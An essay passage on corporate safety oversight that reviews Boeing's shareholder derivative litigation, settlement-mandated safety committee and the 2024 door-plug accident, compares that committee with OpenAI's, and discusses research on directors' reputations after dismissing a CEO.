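Boeing's shareholders sued the company's directors for neglecting safety. Delaware law makes such cases hard to win. Under the *Caremark* doctrine, named after a 1996 case, directors are liable for poor oversight only if they acted in bad faith, for example by making no real effort to set up a system for reporting problems or by knowingly ignoring its warnings.

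In September 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed shareholders' case against Boeing's directors to proceed (*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*). The shareholders alleged that the old board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not discuss safety regularly, and had no procedure requiring managers to report safety problems to it. The judge had to accept these allegations as true at that stage.

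Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021) place the *Boeing* decision in a series of cases that exposed independent directors to personal liability after product safety disasters. The parties settled before trial, so the court never decided whether Boeing's directors were liable.

The court approved the settlement in March 2022. Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, a later ruling in a different case, lists its terms. Boeing was to receive $237.5 million and had to:

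- maintain a safety committee of independent directors
- set up an internal safety organisation that reported to the committee as well as to Boeing's chief engineer
- give the board and the committee regular safety reports
- have at least three directors with knowledge of aerospace, engineering or product safety
- keep the posts of chair and chief executive separate

The settlement made the committee harder to abolish, much as the California memorandum did for OpenAI's committee. Both companies had created their committees voluntarily and later accepted outside terms to resolve a legal problem.

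### The door plug

In January 2024, a door plug, a panel that covers an unused exit, blew off a Boeing 737 MAX at about 15,000 feet. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that four bolts meant to hold the plug were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug to allow a repair, and nobody had recorded its removal or put the bolts back.

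Boeing shareholders sued again after using Section 220, the Delaware law on company records, to obtain the board's papers. As a result, the 2026 ruling describes in unusual detail what a safety committee does. The committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, or about every six weeks. The full board discussed aircraft safety at every meeting.

The committee received regular reports on known risks, recent incidents, fixes for earlier defects and concerns employees had raised. Under its rules, Boeing aimed to inform directors of a serious incident within 24 hours, or as soon as reasonably practicable.

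Boeing's directors had read about many of the weaknesses that contributed to the accident, although not about the missing bolts.

| Reports to the directors | The door plug |
|---|---|
| Spirit AeroSystems, a supplier that made about 70 per cent of each 737 MAX, was delivering flawed fuselages | Workers opened the plug to repair faulty rivets on a fuselage from Spirit |
| Rework, meaning repairs to earlier defects, had increased by 2.4 per cent since 2022 | The bolts came out during rework |
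| Employees' failure to stamp manufacturing records correctly was a compliance risk | Nobody recorded the removal |
| Boeing had fewer people with manufacturing experience after the pandemic | Investigators faulted Boeing's training, guidance and oversight |

Zurn dismissed the case in August 2026. She found that much of the reporting was unrelated to the causes of the accident, and that none of it had alerted directors to continuing violations of law or a coming disaster. For example, a director cannot infer from a slight increase in rework that workers are leaving out bolts.

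Still, the table could have prompted the committee to request an inspection of whether workers recorded every part they removed, since repairs were common and record-keeping was a known problem. Summary figures help directors spot trends, but directors also need someone to check what happens on the factory floor.

Boeing employees could report problems through the company's confidential "Speak Up" system, but they filed fewer reports in 2023 than in 2022. They may have seen fewer problems or been less willing to report them.

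### What the committee changed

Boeing's new committee kept directors better informed about safety. According to the 2021 allegations, directors had no regular way to learn about safety problems before the crashes. Five years later, they had frequent meetings, several kinds of report and colleagues who understood aircraft.

The directors also acted on some of what they learned. In October 2023 they authorised a $100 million investment in Spirit to help with its financial and operating needs. The board had also agreed to slow production to protect quality and safety, according to Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026). Slower production costs an aircraft maker money, so this decision is better evidence that the board was checking management than the number of meetings it held. The evidence would be stronger if managers had opposed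 the decision, but "agreed" suggests that they may have proposed it.

The committee did not make sure that workers followed Boeing's procedures. The accident shows that a company can have attentive, well-informed directors and still deliver an aircraft with missing bolts. Nobody knows how many other accidents the committee helped to prevent, so this one is not enough to conclude that the committee failed.

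The committee also changed the directors' legal position. The lack of a safety committee helped a shareholder case proceed in 2021. In 2026, the committee's extensive records helped directors end another. Nelles, Traps and colleagues, who were among the directors' lawyers, emphasise the court's deference to the board. Delaware law therefore gives companies a reason to create a safety committee and document its work, even if the committee has little effect on safety.

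That incentive is useful if it gives directors information they would otherwise lack. But passing the *Caremark* test is weak evidence of good oversight, because directors can be ineffective without acting in bad faith.

Boeing and OpenAI each built part of a strong committee, and each could usefully copy the other's part. Boeing's committee received information regularly, but the settlement terms that Zurn lists do not include a power to stop deliveries. OpenAI's committee can halt a release, but the company has not published a deadline for informing the committee.

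Outsiders can study Boeing's committee because shareholders obtained its papers and accident investigators examined the aircraft. OpenAI's committee belongs to a nonprofit without shareholders, and no comparable public agency is required to investigate when an AI system causes harm. State and federal officials can demand OpenAI's records to enforce the law, but they might not publish what they find.

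### When directors are punished for acting

Companies that restate their accounts admit that the old figures were wrong, and Boeing could not deny its crashes. Investors in these companies had lost money and wanted stronger oversight. At OpenAI, investors wanted Altman back, and nobody has published a finding on whether the old directors were right about him. Renewed investor confidence might therefore be evidence that oversight has recovered after a fraud, but it is not evidence of that at OpenAI.

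Research on directors who dismiss chief executives offers a closer comparison. *CEO Turnover and Director Reputation* (von Meyerinck, Romer and Schmid, 2021) examines how shareholders voted on outside directors at their other companies after one of their boards forced out its chief executive. Using votes at the other companies separates the effect of the dismissal from anger about problems at the company where it happened.

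After a board dismissed its chief executive, votes against its directors, including withheld votes, rose by 1.2 percentage points at the next election, about a fifth above the average. Support did not fall for directors who had left the board shortly before the dismissal. It also did not fall for directors whose chief executive had died suddenly, so the extra work of finding a successor does not explain the result.

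Directors lost shareholder support after dismissing a chief executive only in some cases, such as when the board had no complete succession plan. Von Meyerinck and colleagues found no group of directors whose reputation improved after a dismissal. They conclude that shareholders often see a dismissal as a sign that the board had failed to supervise the chief executive properly.

Forcing out a chief executive can harm a director's career for three years, according to Board Agenda's *Sacking a CEO can harm a board director's career* (2025), which reports on a newer version of an earlier study. These directors were also more likely to stop serving on boards altogether, and those who found new seats tended to find them at smaller, less prestigious companies.

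OpenAI's directors had only an interim successor ready, so shareholders of an ordinary company might also have given them less support. But few directors would lose their seats over a drop of 1.2 percentage points, while three of the four who dismissed Altman were off the board within a week.

The two groups also differed in their relations with the chief executive. In the study, the directors who lost support were mainly those who had been sympathetic to the chief executive or sat on monitoring committees. Shareholders apparently blamed them for acting too late. At OpenAI, Altman's supporters demanded the resignation of the directors least willing to defer to him, because those directors had acted at all.
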